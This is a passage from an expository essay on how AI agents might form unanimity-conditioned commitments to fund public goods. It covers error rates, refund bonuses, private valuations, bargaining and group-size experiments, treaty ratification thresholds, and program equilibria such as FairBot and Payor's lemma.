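| Country | Cut, no agreement | Welfare, no agreement | Cut, highest total | Welfare, highest total |
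|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 6.75 | 25.3 |
| Total | 6.5 | 24.1 | 20.25 | 45.6 |

Country 1 can cut most cheaply, so the plan with the highest total gives it the largest share of the work. But it benefits least from the cuts, and the plan leaves it with nothing. Country 1 would do better on its own, so the plan is not in the core.

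Heitzig says that a simple Nash equilibrium could still sustain the plan. That can't be right with these numbers, because his first theorem requires every country to do at least as well as it would with no agreement.

To keep country 1 in the agreement, the plan could have it cut by about 7.5 units instead of 9 and have the other two countries cut slightly more than in the original plan. Country 1 then gets the same 5.5 as with no agreement, and total welfare falls by only about 1.5%. The other countries could instead pay country 1 to carry out the original plan, but Heitzig's example doesn't include payments.

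Group deviations matter for Reischmann's repeated mechanism too. When extra units of the public good are worth less than the first ones, Pareto efficiency is no longer enough for an outcome to last, because some members might do better by making a smaller agreement of their own. Reischmann proves that lasting outcomes must then be in a slightly stricter version of the core. If no such outcome exists, the agents keep switching agreements, although arbitrarily small expected payments can prevent this.

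### What agents gain by misstating a threshold

Suppose the six agents with thresholds of 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 7 get 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.18 and 0 per contributed unit. Each agent's stated threshold is then the size of the smallest agreement from which it would gain. When four contribute, the agent that stated 4 gets 1.2. If it states 7 instead, the agents with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 still contribute, and it gets 1.9. None of those three can gain in the same way, because if any one of them states 7, no consistent group remains and all six agents end with 1.0.

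An agent never gains by understating its threshold in a single round, because doing so either changes nothing or makes the agent contribute to an agreement that is too small to benefit it.

The three agents with lower thresholds can protect themselves by exaggerating too. If they state a threshold of 4, the fourth agent cannot leave without ending the agreement. But they have to do this before the fourth agent leaves. Once only three agents contribute, that outcome is also Pareto efficient, because the fourth agent would be worse off if it came back. If the three then raised their thresholds, they would lose what they had gained, and short-sighted agents would not take that risk.

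An agent that gains little from an agreement has the most reason to bluff. The fourth agent risks only 0.2 by refusing and could gain 0.7, so refusing is its better choice if it thinks the others are more than 22% likely to contribute anyway. In the ten-member agreement, that figure is 74%. Several agents may also bluff at once. If all ten agents in the running example state a threshold of 4, six can refuse and the other four will still contribute, but if a seventh refuses, nobody contributes.

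How easily agents can bluff depends on how much they can see. Participants in Reischmann's experiment saw every threshold the others had stated in earlier rounds, so they could work out whether a group would continue without them. Oechssler's mechanism hides the original statements and shows only the adjusted ones, so agents can't see who would have settled for less. But an agent can still overstate its threshold in the first round, when there is no earlier outcome to protect.

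The order of offers also matters, because agents that move early and offer as much as they can without ending up worse off give away most of their gain. For Heitzig's three countries, each of the six possible orders leads to a different corner of the core. He also ran 100 simulations in which countries held back a random part of their offers, and nearly all came close to the core within 30 rounds. However, the simulated countries did not try to work out how much they could safely hold back.

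## Why requiring everyone gets harder as the group grows

When a contract needs every signature, each agent is pivotal only if all the others sign, which gets less likely as the group grows. To compare groups of different sizes, suppose that a contributed unit always returns 3 in total, split equally among the members. In a group of 100, each agent then receives 0.03 from each unit. Everyone still ends with 3.0 if all contribute and 1.0 if nobody does, so the agreement benefits each member as much as in the ten-agent game.

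### Errors

An agent that wants to sign can still crash, misread the contract or miss the deadline. If n agents each sign independently with probability p, all of them sign with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each agent signs | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

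A group of ten agents has a 90% chance of full agreement if each agent has a failure rate of about 1%, but a group of 100 needs a rate of about 0.1% per agent for the same chance.

As the group grows, an agent also needs more confidence in each of the others before it wants to sign. With a signing cost of 0.01 and no bonus, the confidence needed is 56% in a group of ten, 95% in a group of 100 and 99.5% in a group of 1,000.

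The table assumes that agents fail independently. Agents that run on the same model or cloud service will often fail together, which makes the contract more likely to succeed. If a shared outage stopped all 100 agents 5% of the time and they never failed otherwise, the contract would succeed 95% of the time instead of 0.6%.

Letting agents try again helps even more. If 100 agents each have a 5% failure rate, getting every signature takes about 169 attempts on average when any failure makes everyone start again, but only 2.2 when signatures stay valid and only the missing agents retry. Accidental failures to sign are therefore easy to repair, as long as the deadline leaves time for a few attempts.

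Errors are harder to deal with once the agents have started contributing. Suppose they contribute in every round, and the agreement collapses if a monitor reports that anyone has defected. If the monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each agent in each round, ten agents face a 10% chance of collapse per round and 50 agents face a 39% chance. If a collapse is permanent, the agreement has a 37% chance of lasting ten rounds with ten agents and a 0.7% chance with 50. Requiring a second, independent report before anyone reacts would cut the risk for 50 agents to 0.5% per round, but a real defector might be able to defect for an extra round while the monitor checks.

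### The cost of refund bonuses

A refund bonus can make an agent willing to sign whatever it expects of the others, but it doesn't stop the agent from crashing. The organiser then has to pay everyone who did sign. On average np agents sign, and npⁿ of these signatures belong to contracts that succeed, so with a bonus of b the organiser expects to pay

b × n × (p − pⁿ).

With a bonus of 0.1 and a 95% chance that each agent signs, this comes to 0.35 for ten agents and 9.4 for 100.

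The organiser could recover the money by charging a fee when the contract succeeds. To break even, it would have to charge each member about 0.06 in a group of ten, but almost 16 in a group of 100, where the agreement is worth only 2.0 to each. At a fee of 1.9, the organiser can break even with at most 59 agents. Cutting the bonus to 0.02 raises this limit only to 89. Making agents more reliable helps far more. If each agent signs 99% of the time, the fee for 100 agents is 0.17, even with the original bonus.

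### Private valuations

Even agents that never make mistakes can fail to agree if each alone knows what the project is worth to it. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each agent privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent of each other. The paper proves that, under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of agents increases. It also gives an example where this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

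The problem arises in more than one kind of contract. Xi and Xie (2021) explain in *Strength in Numbers* that the result covers any scheme in which agents have no reason to lie about their valuations, no agent is worse off for taking part, and the payments cover the cost. The result also assumes that the cost grows in proportion to the size of the group.

A small example shows why large groups fail. A project costs 1.5 per agent and is worth either 1 or 3 to each agent, with equal probability. On average it is worth 2 per agent, so a large group should almost always go ahead. But agents that value it at 1 will pay at most 1, so those that value it at 3 have to pay at least 2 on average. Each agent that values it at 3 could save money by claiming to value it at 1, and will tell the truth only if a low report makes the project less likely to go ahead.

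Let H be the chance that the project goes ahead when a particular agent reports 3, and L the chance when it reports 1. An agent that reports 1 pays at most L on average. An agent with a valuation of 3 can expect at least 3L − L = 2L by lying, so it will pay at most 3H − 2L for telling the truth. The average payment is therefore at most (3H − L)/2, while the average cost per agent is 1.5 × (H + L)/2. The payments cover the cost only if

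H ≥ (5/3) × L.

So a single agent's report has to make the project at least two thirds more likely. In a large group, one report can have that large an effect only if the project rarely goes ahead.

| Agents | Chance that the project is worth its cost | Highest possible chance of funding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 21% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 1.6% |

This difficulty arises only when some members might value the project at less than their share of the cost. If the project were worth at least 1.5 to every agent, each could pay 1.5. In the ten-agent game, everyone knows that each agent gains 2.0, so no agent's valuation is private.

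The result also depends on how fast the project's cost grows with the group. Xi and Xie find that the most an organiser can collect grows with the square root of the number of agents. Roughly, each of n agents has about a 1/√n chance of being pivotal and will pay only in proportion to that chance, so together they pay about √n. If the cost grows more slowly than this, their mechanism funds the project with probability approaching one. A software library that costs the same however many agents use it therefore gets easier to fund as the group grows. But in a unanimity-conditioned commitment every member gives something up, so the total cost grows in proportion to the group, which is faster than √n.

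In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a profit-seeking organiser that doesn't know how likely each valuation is. The organiser designs its scheme to do as well as possible in the worst case, then in the next worst, and so on. If the public good's cost per agent stays constant, large groups have an appreciable chance of getting it only when nearly all members value it highly. By contrast, the same approach leads to efficient outcomes when a seller designs a menu of products or an auction.

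Xi and Xie point to one known way around the problem. Kosenok and Severinov showed in 2008 that a scheme with all three properties can be fully efficient if agents' valuations are correlated. An organiser can then use some agents' reports to estimate others' valuations, but it has to know exactly how the valuations are related.

### Bargaining over shares

Each member of the ten-agent game gives one unit and gains 2.0, so they have nothing to bargain over. If they could contribute different amounts or pay each other, they would have to decide how to divide the gain. A unanimity rule would then encourage each member to hold out for a larger share.

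*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) studies this with players dividing a fixed prize. At the start of each round, every player can commit to rejecting any share below a minimum it chooses. Each commitment has the same probability of holding and otherwise lapses, for example because new evidence gives the player an excuse to back down. A randomly chosen player, whose own commitment no longer binds it, then proposes a division. If too few players accept, they try again in the next round, and all of them lose something from the delay.

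Suppose three players each expect 0.3 if the talks go to another round. The two who respond to a proposal can each demand 0.35, which leaves the proposer with 0.3 and produces an immediate agreement. But if one responder's commitment lapses, the proposer can give that player 0.3 and keep the extra 0.05. This tempts the other responder to demand 0.40 from the start. That responder gains 0.05 if its rival's commitment lapses and loses 0.05 if the commitment holds, because the talks then go to another round. So demanding more is worthwhile if commitments hold less than half the time.

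In larger groups, more commitments can lapse, so there is more to gain from an aggressive demand. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that an equilibrium with immediate agreement exists under unanimity only if

ρⁿ⁻² ≥ 1/2,

where ρ is the probability that a commitment holds. At 90%, this allows at most eight players. Even in the fastest equilibrium in which all players make the same demand, nine players need 1.8 rounds on average, ten need 4.4 and twelve need 54. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone demands the whole gain, so almost all the commitments have to lapse before the players agree.

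If the rule requires one vote fewer than unanimity, the delay disappears in every equilibrium that Miettinen and Vanberg consider. The others can leave out whoever demands the most, so players lower their demands to make sure they are in the majority.

This remedy works much less well for public goods. A player left out of the division gets nothing, so players compete to get into a winning majority. But agents can enjoy a public good without contributing to it, so they compete to stay out of an agreement that will go ahead without them.

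The effect of group size also depends on how often the players can meet. When rounds follow each other almost continuously, commitments rarely lapse within a single round, so the equilibrium with immediate agreement exists for any group size. Miettinen and Vanberg conclude that unanimity is especially harmful when there are many players and long gaps between sessions. International organisations often have both. The World Trade Organization, for example, missed a deadline in December 2002 because one member blocked consensus.

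### Experiments with groups of different sizes

The most relevant experiments let volunteers form a binding agreement. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), groups of four played 20 rounds. Each person had 20 points per round, and every contributed point returned 0.4 points to each member in one version and 0.65 in another. People first said whether they were willing to commit. The volunteers learned how many of them there were and then voted on the agreement. If all of them voted yes, they had to contribute everything and share a cost of 2 points, while non-volunteers could still contribute nothing.

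Groups formed an agreement in 43% of attempts at the lower return and 61% at the higher one. About three quarters of these agreements included all four people. At the lower return, people contributed 10.6 points on average, compared with 5.0 in groups that could not form agreements. At the higher return, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

The volunteers often rejected agreements that would have made them better off. At the lower return, an agreement among three people would have paid each member about 23 points instead of 20, but the fourth person would have received 44. When three of the four people volunteered, the agreement passed only 23% of the time. When all four volunteered, it passed 69% of the time overall and 94% of the time in the last five rounds. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections mainly to a dislike of unfairness.

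In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the experiment with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. Each student had 10 points per round, joining an agreement cost 1 point, and every contributed point returned 2.4 points in total. An agreement among a given share of the group was therefore equally profitable at every group size.

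| | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Attempts in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Votes passed when everyone volunteered | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Votes passed when at least three quarters but not all volunteered | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Groups with a member who always rejected such partial agreements | 42% | 77% | 90% |
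| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

(The printed instructions for groups of twelve give each member's return as 0.15 per point, although 2.4 divided by twelve is 0.2. If the students saw the lower figure, the largest groups had weaker incentives than intended. The figures for groups of eight are unaffected.)

In groups of every size, about 20% of the students always voted against agreements that covered most of the group but not all of it. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one such student, just as it is more likely to contain an agent that fails to sign. One objector could stop an agreement among eleven of twelve students that would have paid each member 21 points instead of 10.

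The objectors almost always voted yes when everyone had volunteered, so they might have voted no at other times in the hope of bringing in the people who stayed out. After volunteers rejected an agreement that covered most of the group, someone who had stayed out joined in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four, but only 28% of the time in the larger groups.

Another experiment suggests that people don't become less cooperative as groups grow. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, asked the same people how much they would contribute in groups of different sizes, depending on what the others gave. The share who cooperated if others did was about the same at each size. But when everyone is required, a larger group needs more people to agree at once.

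Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment made agreement harder in one respect than a unanimity-conditioned commitment would. Nobody told the students that an agreement had to include everyone, so a student who stayed out could hope that the others would go ahead. A rule requiring everyone to join helped the groups of ten that McEvoy and colleagues tested.

More encouragingly, Oechssler cites a 2025 experiment by Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni as showing that a conditional contribution mechanism works in groups as large as 15. He gives no success rate to compare with Detemple and Kosfeld's 11%. An important difference is that participants in the mechanism he describes state their own conditions and don't vote on anyone else's. Suppose one person in a group of twelve never contributes, another will contribute only if all twelve do, and the other ten each want at least six contributors. In Detemple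 and Kosfeld's experiment, the second person could volunteer and then veto the agreement. If a mechanism instead selects the largest group whose conditions are all met, that person is left out and the other ten contribute.

### Lowering the threshold

The obvious way to cope with errors is to require fewer signatures. If 100 agents each sign 95% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least 90 sign. Requiring 90 signatures instead of all 100 raises the average payoff from 1.01 to 2.88.

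This assumes that the agents keep trying to sign, which they have little reason to do. With a threshold of 90, an agent is pivotal only if exactly 89 of the other 99 sign. This happens about 1.6% of the time, and the agent then gains 1.7 by signing. But about 97% of the time, at least 90 others sign, and the agent loses 0.97 by signing too. On average, it loses 0.92 by signing, almost as much as it would lose by contributing without a contract. If the contract needs all 100 agents, signing gains an agent only about 0.01 on average, but it never makes the agent worse off.

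Agents that understand this will stay out on purpose, using up the spare places. Once ten have decided to do so, the other 90 must all sign, and the chance of that is only 1%. The lower threshold then lets ten agents free-ride without protecting the agreement against errors.

A better design would treat refusals and failures differently. All 100 agents would have to sign, with several chances to do so, but the agreement would survive if up to ten of them later failed to deliver. Deposits like those Gerber and Wichardt propose would stop agents from failing on purpose. A deposit of 1 is enough, because an agent saves only 0.97 by not contributing. An honest agent with a 5% failure rate would lose 0.05 on average, and the contract could share the forfeited deposits among the members. This design tolerates errors, but one agent can still block the agreement by refusing to sign.

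### Graded responses and smaller groups

Members could also respond to a missing agent by reducing their contributions instead of withdrawing them entirely. Heitzig's conditional commitment functions allow this because they can rise gradually with the others' contributions. The reduction still has to be large enough to deter free riding. In the group of 100, suppose each missing agent makes the others cut their contributions by 35%, and the agreement lapses if seven or more are missing. An agent that refuses to sign when everyone else does then gets 2.93 instead of 3.0, and refusing doesn't leave an agent better off in any other case.

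If each agent fails 1% of the time, the group makes 70% of the possible contributions under this rule, compared with 37% under strict unanimity. At a failure rate of 5%, the figures are 16% and 0.6%. Graded responses help, but each missing agent still reduces the group's contributions by more than a third, so the agents still need to be reliable.

A different kind of compromise is to ask for smaller contributions. Detemple and Kosfeld cite an experiment that let groups of ten choose a minimum level of cooperation and found no improvement over an agreement that required full contributions.

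Splitting the group reduces the number of agents that must all sign. If 100 agents form two groups of 50 and each agent signs 99% of the time, each group has a 61% chance of success, compared with 37% for all 100 together. Ten groups of ten would each succeed 90% of the time if their members signed at that rate, but the members would not want to sign. Each would give up one unit and get back only 0.3, because most of the benefit goes to the other 90 agents. A group needs at least 34 members before they gain from contributing together. Small groups therefore work best when the benefits are local, as when ten agents share a database that nobody else uses.

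Experiments on voluntary subgroups have had mixed results. Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues, in *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, let people join a partnership that divided its members' contribution costs equally. In theory, partners should contribute everything, but partnerships didn't always form or reach the best size, and partners often contributed less than they could. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, tested a simple version of William Nordhaus's proposal for a club of countries that cut emissions and penalise outsiders. The club increased cooperation but didn't leave participants better off overall than voluntary contributions did.

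### Minimum participation in treaties

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them, which makes them assurance contracts among governments. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions, needed ratification by 55 countries, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

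The second condition gives large emitters more weight, so a small country that stays out can't block the treaty, but one large country can become pivotal. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%. After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia, which ratified in 2004. The protocol took effect the following year. As Kosfeld and colleagues recount, Australia's environment minister had said in 2001 that he did not think the protocol would succeed without the United States.

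Like any threshold short of unanimity, a clause of this kind means that a country can gain by staying out once the minimum is met. It also usually governs only whether a treaty takes effect. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol several years after it took effect, and the protocol stayed in force for the remaining members.

Detemple and Kosfeld point to two other ways climate agreements have avoided needing unanimous consent to binding rules. The Paris Agreement relies on voluntary targets without formal enforcement. The European Union's emissions trading system has binding rules, but it can use majority voting because the EU already has institutions to back those rules. A group of unrelated AI agents would need similar institutions before a majority could bind the rest.

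### What reliable software would change

Better software would help most with simple errors. If each agent has a 0.01% chance of failing to sign, 100 agents all sign about 99% of the time, and 1,000 agents about 90% of the time. Fewer errors would also reduce the organiser's expected spending on bonuses. False accusations may persist, because they depend on how well a monitor can observe what the agents have done. Each extra member also adds another program to inspect.

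Software could make bargaining either easier or harder. Agents that negotiate in milliseconds lose little from each extra round. They may also be able to commit more firmly than people can, and 100 players can reach an immediate agreement if each commitment holds at least 99.3% of the time. But if they all firmly commit to demanding the whole gain, they will almost never agree. A contract with fixed terms, which agents can only accept or reject, avoids this danger, but it may not suit agents with different costs and benefits.

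Programs that care only about their own payoffs would not veto a profitable agreement for seeming unfair. That would remove one obstacle that Detemple and Kosfeld found, but it might lead to smaller agreements. Their theory predicts that purely self-interested players in a group of twelve would form an agreement with six members. Each member would get 11 points instead of 10, while each outsider would get 22.

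Private valuations would probably remain a problem even if every agent were perfectly reliable. Inspecting an agent's code and instructions can show what value it places on a project, but not whether its owner gave it an honest figure. An owner who wants to pay less can tell the agent that the project is worth little. The rest of the group can check that figure only if the value depends on something they can observe, such as how often the agent has used a shared service.

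## Agents that read or run each other's code

Reading an agent's code can reveal what the agent will do, though it may not reveal what a project is worth to the agent's owner. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the others' code and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

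The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate his main theorem. A set of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by acting independently, and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. (The theorem restricts which programs players may submit, because some programs never finish.)

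In the ten-agent game, where an agent can always secure 1.0 by keeping its unit, the theorem allows full cooperation. Like Kalai and colleagues' similar theorem for commitment devices, it also allows much worse outcomes and does not determine which outcome the agents will reach.

### Comparing the text

The simplest unanimous program for the ten-agent game, which researchers call CliqueBot, is "contribute if the other nine programs are identical to this one, and otherwise keep the unit". If all ten agents submit it, each ends with 3.0. If one agent submits anything else, the other nine programs find a mismatch and keep their units, so that agent gets at most 1.0. As with the lawyers in the divorce example, the condition is not circular.

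The comparison is too strict. Suppose one of the ten developers leaves an extra space at the end of a line. That program still does exactly what the others do, but its text differs by one character, so all ten agents keep their units and end with 1.0. The developers could agree to ignore spaces and comments, but somebody might also rename a variable or reorder two instructions, and no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

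As with the contracts in the estate agent's office, an exact match is likely only if the developers talk beforehand. Later researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other programs do, regardless of how those programs are written.

### What a program can prove

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that read each other's code and use mathematical proof to decide whether to cooperate. The best known, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. It can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from its own, and it never cooperates with one that defects.

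A proof in this sense is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check every line. A statement is provable if it is the last line of such a list. The usual axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, which describe the whole numbers. They are enough to reason about software because programs and proofs are texts, and every text can be encoded as a number. The same system can therefore express claims about what it can prove.

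"⊢ x" means that the system proves x. "□x" is a statement inside the system meaning that x has a proof. "x → y" means "if x, then y".

FairBot seems to face the old circularity when it meets a copy of itself, since each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, settles the matter:

if ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x.

Let x be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code tells it to cooperate if x has a proof, and the proof system can prove this by examining the code, so ⊢ □x → x. By Löb's theorem, x is then provable, so both copies find the proof and cooperate. Agents in Heitzig's mechanism needed a rule that selects the largest outcome consistent with their promises. The two FairBots don't need such a rule, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of cooperation exists.

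A real program can't search forever, so it must limit the length of the proofs it considers. A FairBot with such a limit defects unless it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of this FairBot cooperate if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues confirmed this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

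The default action matters. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects will defect against each other, even though the program sounds friendlier than FairBot. The argument is the same as before, with proofs of defection replacing proofs of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets the limited FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and each proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

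### Three agents and Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, extends this kind of cooperation to groups with a shorter argument. Let E be the statement that all three agents in a group cooperate, and let □x now mean that all three can prove x. (Each agent may use its own proof system, as long as it includes Peano arithmetic.) Each agent cooperates if it can prove

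□E → E,

or in words, "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". Critch describes this as checking that the group is trustworthy before joining it.

If all three agents can prove the statement, all three cooperate, which makes E true. Anyone who reads their code can see this, so

⊢ □(□E → E) → E.

A lemma by James Payor states that this is enough to prove E. It uses two rules about provability. If the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. If "x → y" and x are both provable, so is y. In the table, x stands for "everyone cooperates", and a group is "trustworthy" if □x → x holds.

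| Step | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x → (□x → x) | If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy. | True by logic alone |
| 2 | ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | If it is provable that everyone cooperates, it is provable that the group is trustworthy. | Step 1 and the two rules |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | If it is provable that the group is trustworthy, everyone cooperates. | The agents' code |
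| 4 | ⊢ □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□x → x) | It is provable that the group is trustworthy. | Step 4 and the first rule |
| 6 | ⊢ x | Everyone cooperates. | Steps 3 and 5 |

The argument relies mainly on step 3, the only step that depends on the agents. It isn't limited to three agents, so the ten agents could use it too. They could each use a different programming language, as long as every program follows the condition and the other agents can verify this.

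### Adding an agent that always defects

Suppose a fourth agent joins the group and always defects. E becomes "all four cooperate", which the other three can prove false by reading the fourth agent's code. Because E is false, the condition "if E is provable, then E" holds only if E is not provable. A proof of E would contradict the proof that E is false, so to satisfy their condition, the three agents would have to prove that their own proof system contains no contradictions.

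By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The three agents find no proof, so they all defect and none is exploited. In the ten-agent game, one such defector leaves all ten agents with 1.0, as under any unanimity-conditioned commitment.

This protection requires the agents to cooperate *only* if they find the proof. Critch's theorem makes the weaker assumption that they cooperate if they find it, which an agent that always cooperates also satisfies. The theorem therefore covers groups that include such an agent, but a defector could exploit that agent.

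The ten agents could drop the unanimity requirement by replacing E with "at least nine of us contribute". Payor's lemma then works for any nine agents that use the new condition, even if the tenth never contributes. But this lets one agent free-ride, as a threshold of nine does in an assurance contract.

### Comparing Payor's lemma with Löb's theorem

When all the agents share one proof system, Löb's theorem implies that □(□E → E) and □E are equivalent, where E is the statement that everyone cooperates. An agent that follows Critch's condition therefore cooperates in exactly the same cases as one that looks for a proof of E.

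Critch's argument uses Payor's lemma and takes about six lines of logic by his count, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem. This could matter for a program that searches only short proofs. Payor's lemma also avoids the self-referring sentence constructed in the usual proof of Löb's theorem.

The post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) argues that the shorter route, through Payor's lemma, is also more intuitive. A Kripke frame is a diagram of possible worlds joined by arrows. A statement counts as provable in one world if it is true in every world that the arrows from that world lead to. To show that two programs cooperate, one assumes that the first defects and follows the arrows until reaching a contradiction. This takes two steps with Payor's lemma and four with Löb's theorem. The two steps can be read as the program imagining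 its opponent and then the imagined opponent imagining the program, while the four steps have no such natural reading.

The post presented its program as a new kind of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, then my opponent cooperates". The title of a July 2026 follow-up acknowledged that this was just the original FairBot. The two programs are equivalent by Löb's theorem, much as they are for groups.

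The same author later added that they had not tried the simplest test, a match against a program that always defects. FairBot does defect in that match, but proving this requires assuming that the proof system is consistent. The assumption causes trouble for more demanding programs, such as one that cooperates with FairBot but exploits agents that cooperate unconditionally. To tell the two apart, such a program has to prove that FairBot would defect against a defector. PrudentBot, a program of this kind from the 2014 paper, makes that check in a stronger proof system.

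Limits on proof length create a similar difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with the limited FairBot, but to prove this, FairBot must show that the other program's search fails, and that proof may be longer than any the search covers. It is not known whether FairBot can find such a proof within its own limit. This suggests that "contribute if you find evidence of cooperation" is easier for others to verify than "contribute unless you find evidence of cheating".

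### From proof to probability

Agents can rarely prove what others will do, but they may be fairly sure of it. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) therefore replaces "x is provable" with "the probability of x is above some fixed level", such as 90%. One of the two rules about provability then fails, because an agent could be 91% sure of both x and "x → y" but only 82% sure of y.

Payor's lemma still holds because its proof needs only a weaker rule. If "x → y" is proved outright, then y is at least as likely as x, so whenever the probability of x exceeds 90%, the probability of y does too. Step 2 applies this rule to step 1, which is true by logic alone. The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on the stronger rule, so it does not carry over in the same way.

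*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) derives a similar result in a logic designed for agents that reason about their own probabilities. Its author later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" but standing by some of the intuitions behind it.

The probabilistic lemma also doesn't show that agents are safe from defectors, and agents that reason with probabilities seem less safe in one respect than agents that rely on proofs. Suppose an agent knows that one member of the group will defect. It gives E a probability of zero, and if it knows its own beliefs well, it is certain that it does not believe E. The statement "if I believe E, then E" is then trivially true because its first half is false. An agent that cooperates whenever it is confident of this statement would cooperate with the defector. An agent that relies on proofs avoids this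 mistake because, by Gödel's theorem, it cannot prove that no proof of E exists. An agent that reasons with probabilities would need some other safeguard.

### Running the other programs

Searching through every proof up to a useful length would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by reasoning about them rather than running them. Instead of searching for proofs, a program could run its opponent's code and copy the result. The danger is that the opponent does the same and neither ever finishes.

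Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and does whatever the opponent does. If both players submit it, each run starts another until one cooperates outright. The waiting runs then copy this decision one after another, so both players always cooperate. With ε at 1%, a chain contains 100 runs on average. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 1% of the time.

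With more players, a program that checks everyone has to run n − 1 others. It does so with probability 1 − ε, so each run starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) new ones on average. If this number is above one, the runs can multiply without end. To be sure of finishing, the players need

ε ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1).

| Players | New runs started by each run, with ε at 1% | Smallest ε that ensures the programs finish |
|---|---|---|
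| 2 | 0.99 | Any ε above 0 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 8.91 | 8/9 |

An ε of 8/9 would make the promise too weak to deter defection in the ten-agent game. Nine agents that contribute outright 8/9 of the time contribute eight units on average, even against a defector, who would then earn 3.4 instead of 3.0. Deterring the defector requires an ε below about 0.74, so no value of ε both deters defection and ensures that the programs finish.

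A simple remedy in this game is for each program to contribute outright with probability ε and otherwise run only one of the other nine, chosen at random, and copy its choice. Each run then starts at most one more. If one of the ten agents always defects, the chain of runs will usually reach it before any program contributes outright. With ε at 1%, the other nine contribute only about 8% of the time, and the defector gets about 1.2. If nobody defects, all ten always contribute.

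### Not knowing whom to punish

Random checking works in the ten-agent game because the response to a defection is the same no matter which agent defected. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player example in which the response has to be aimed at the right player.

Players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives all three players 3, while defecting gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 from player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other, without changing its own payoff. If players 2 and 3 both cooperate, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects and nobody responds, player 2 gets 11. If only player 1 responds, by taking 3 from player 2, player 2 still gets 8. Player 2 gets less than 6 only if player 3 also defects, which reduces player 2's payoff to 5.

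Suppose player 1 runs one of the other programs at random and sees player 2 defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may be responding to a run in which it saw player 3 defect. If player 1 guesses wrong about which happened, it takes 3 from the victim and gives it to the culprit. Two players who respond correctly to defections can therefore look like two defectors.

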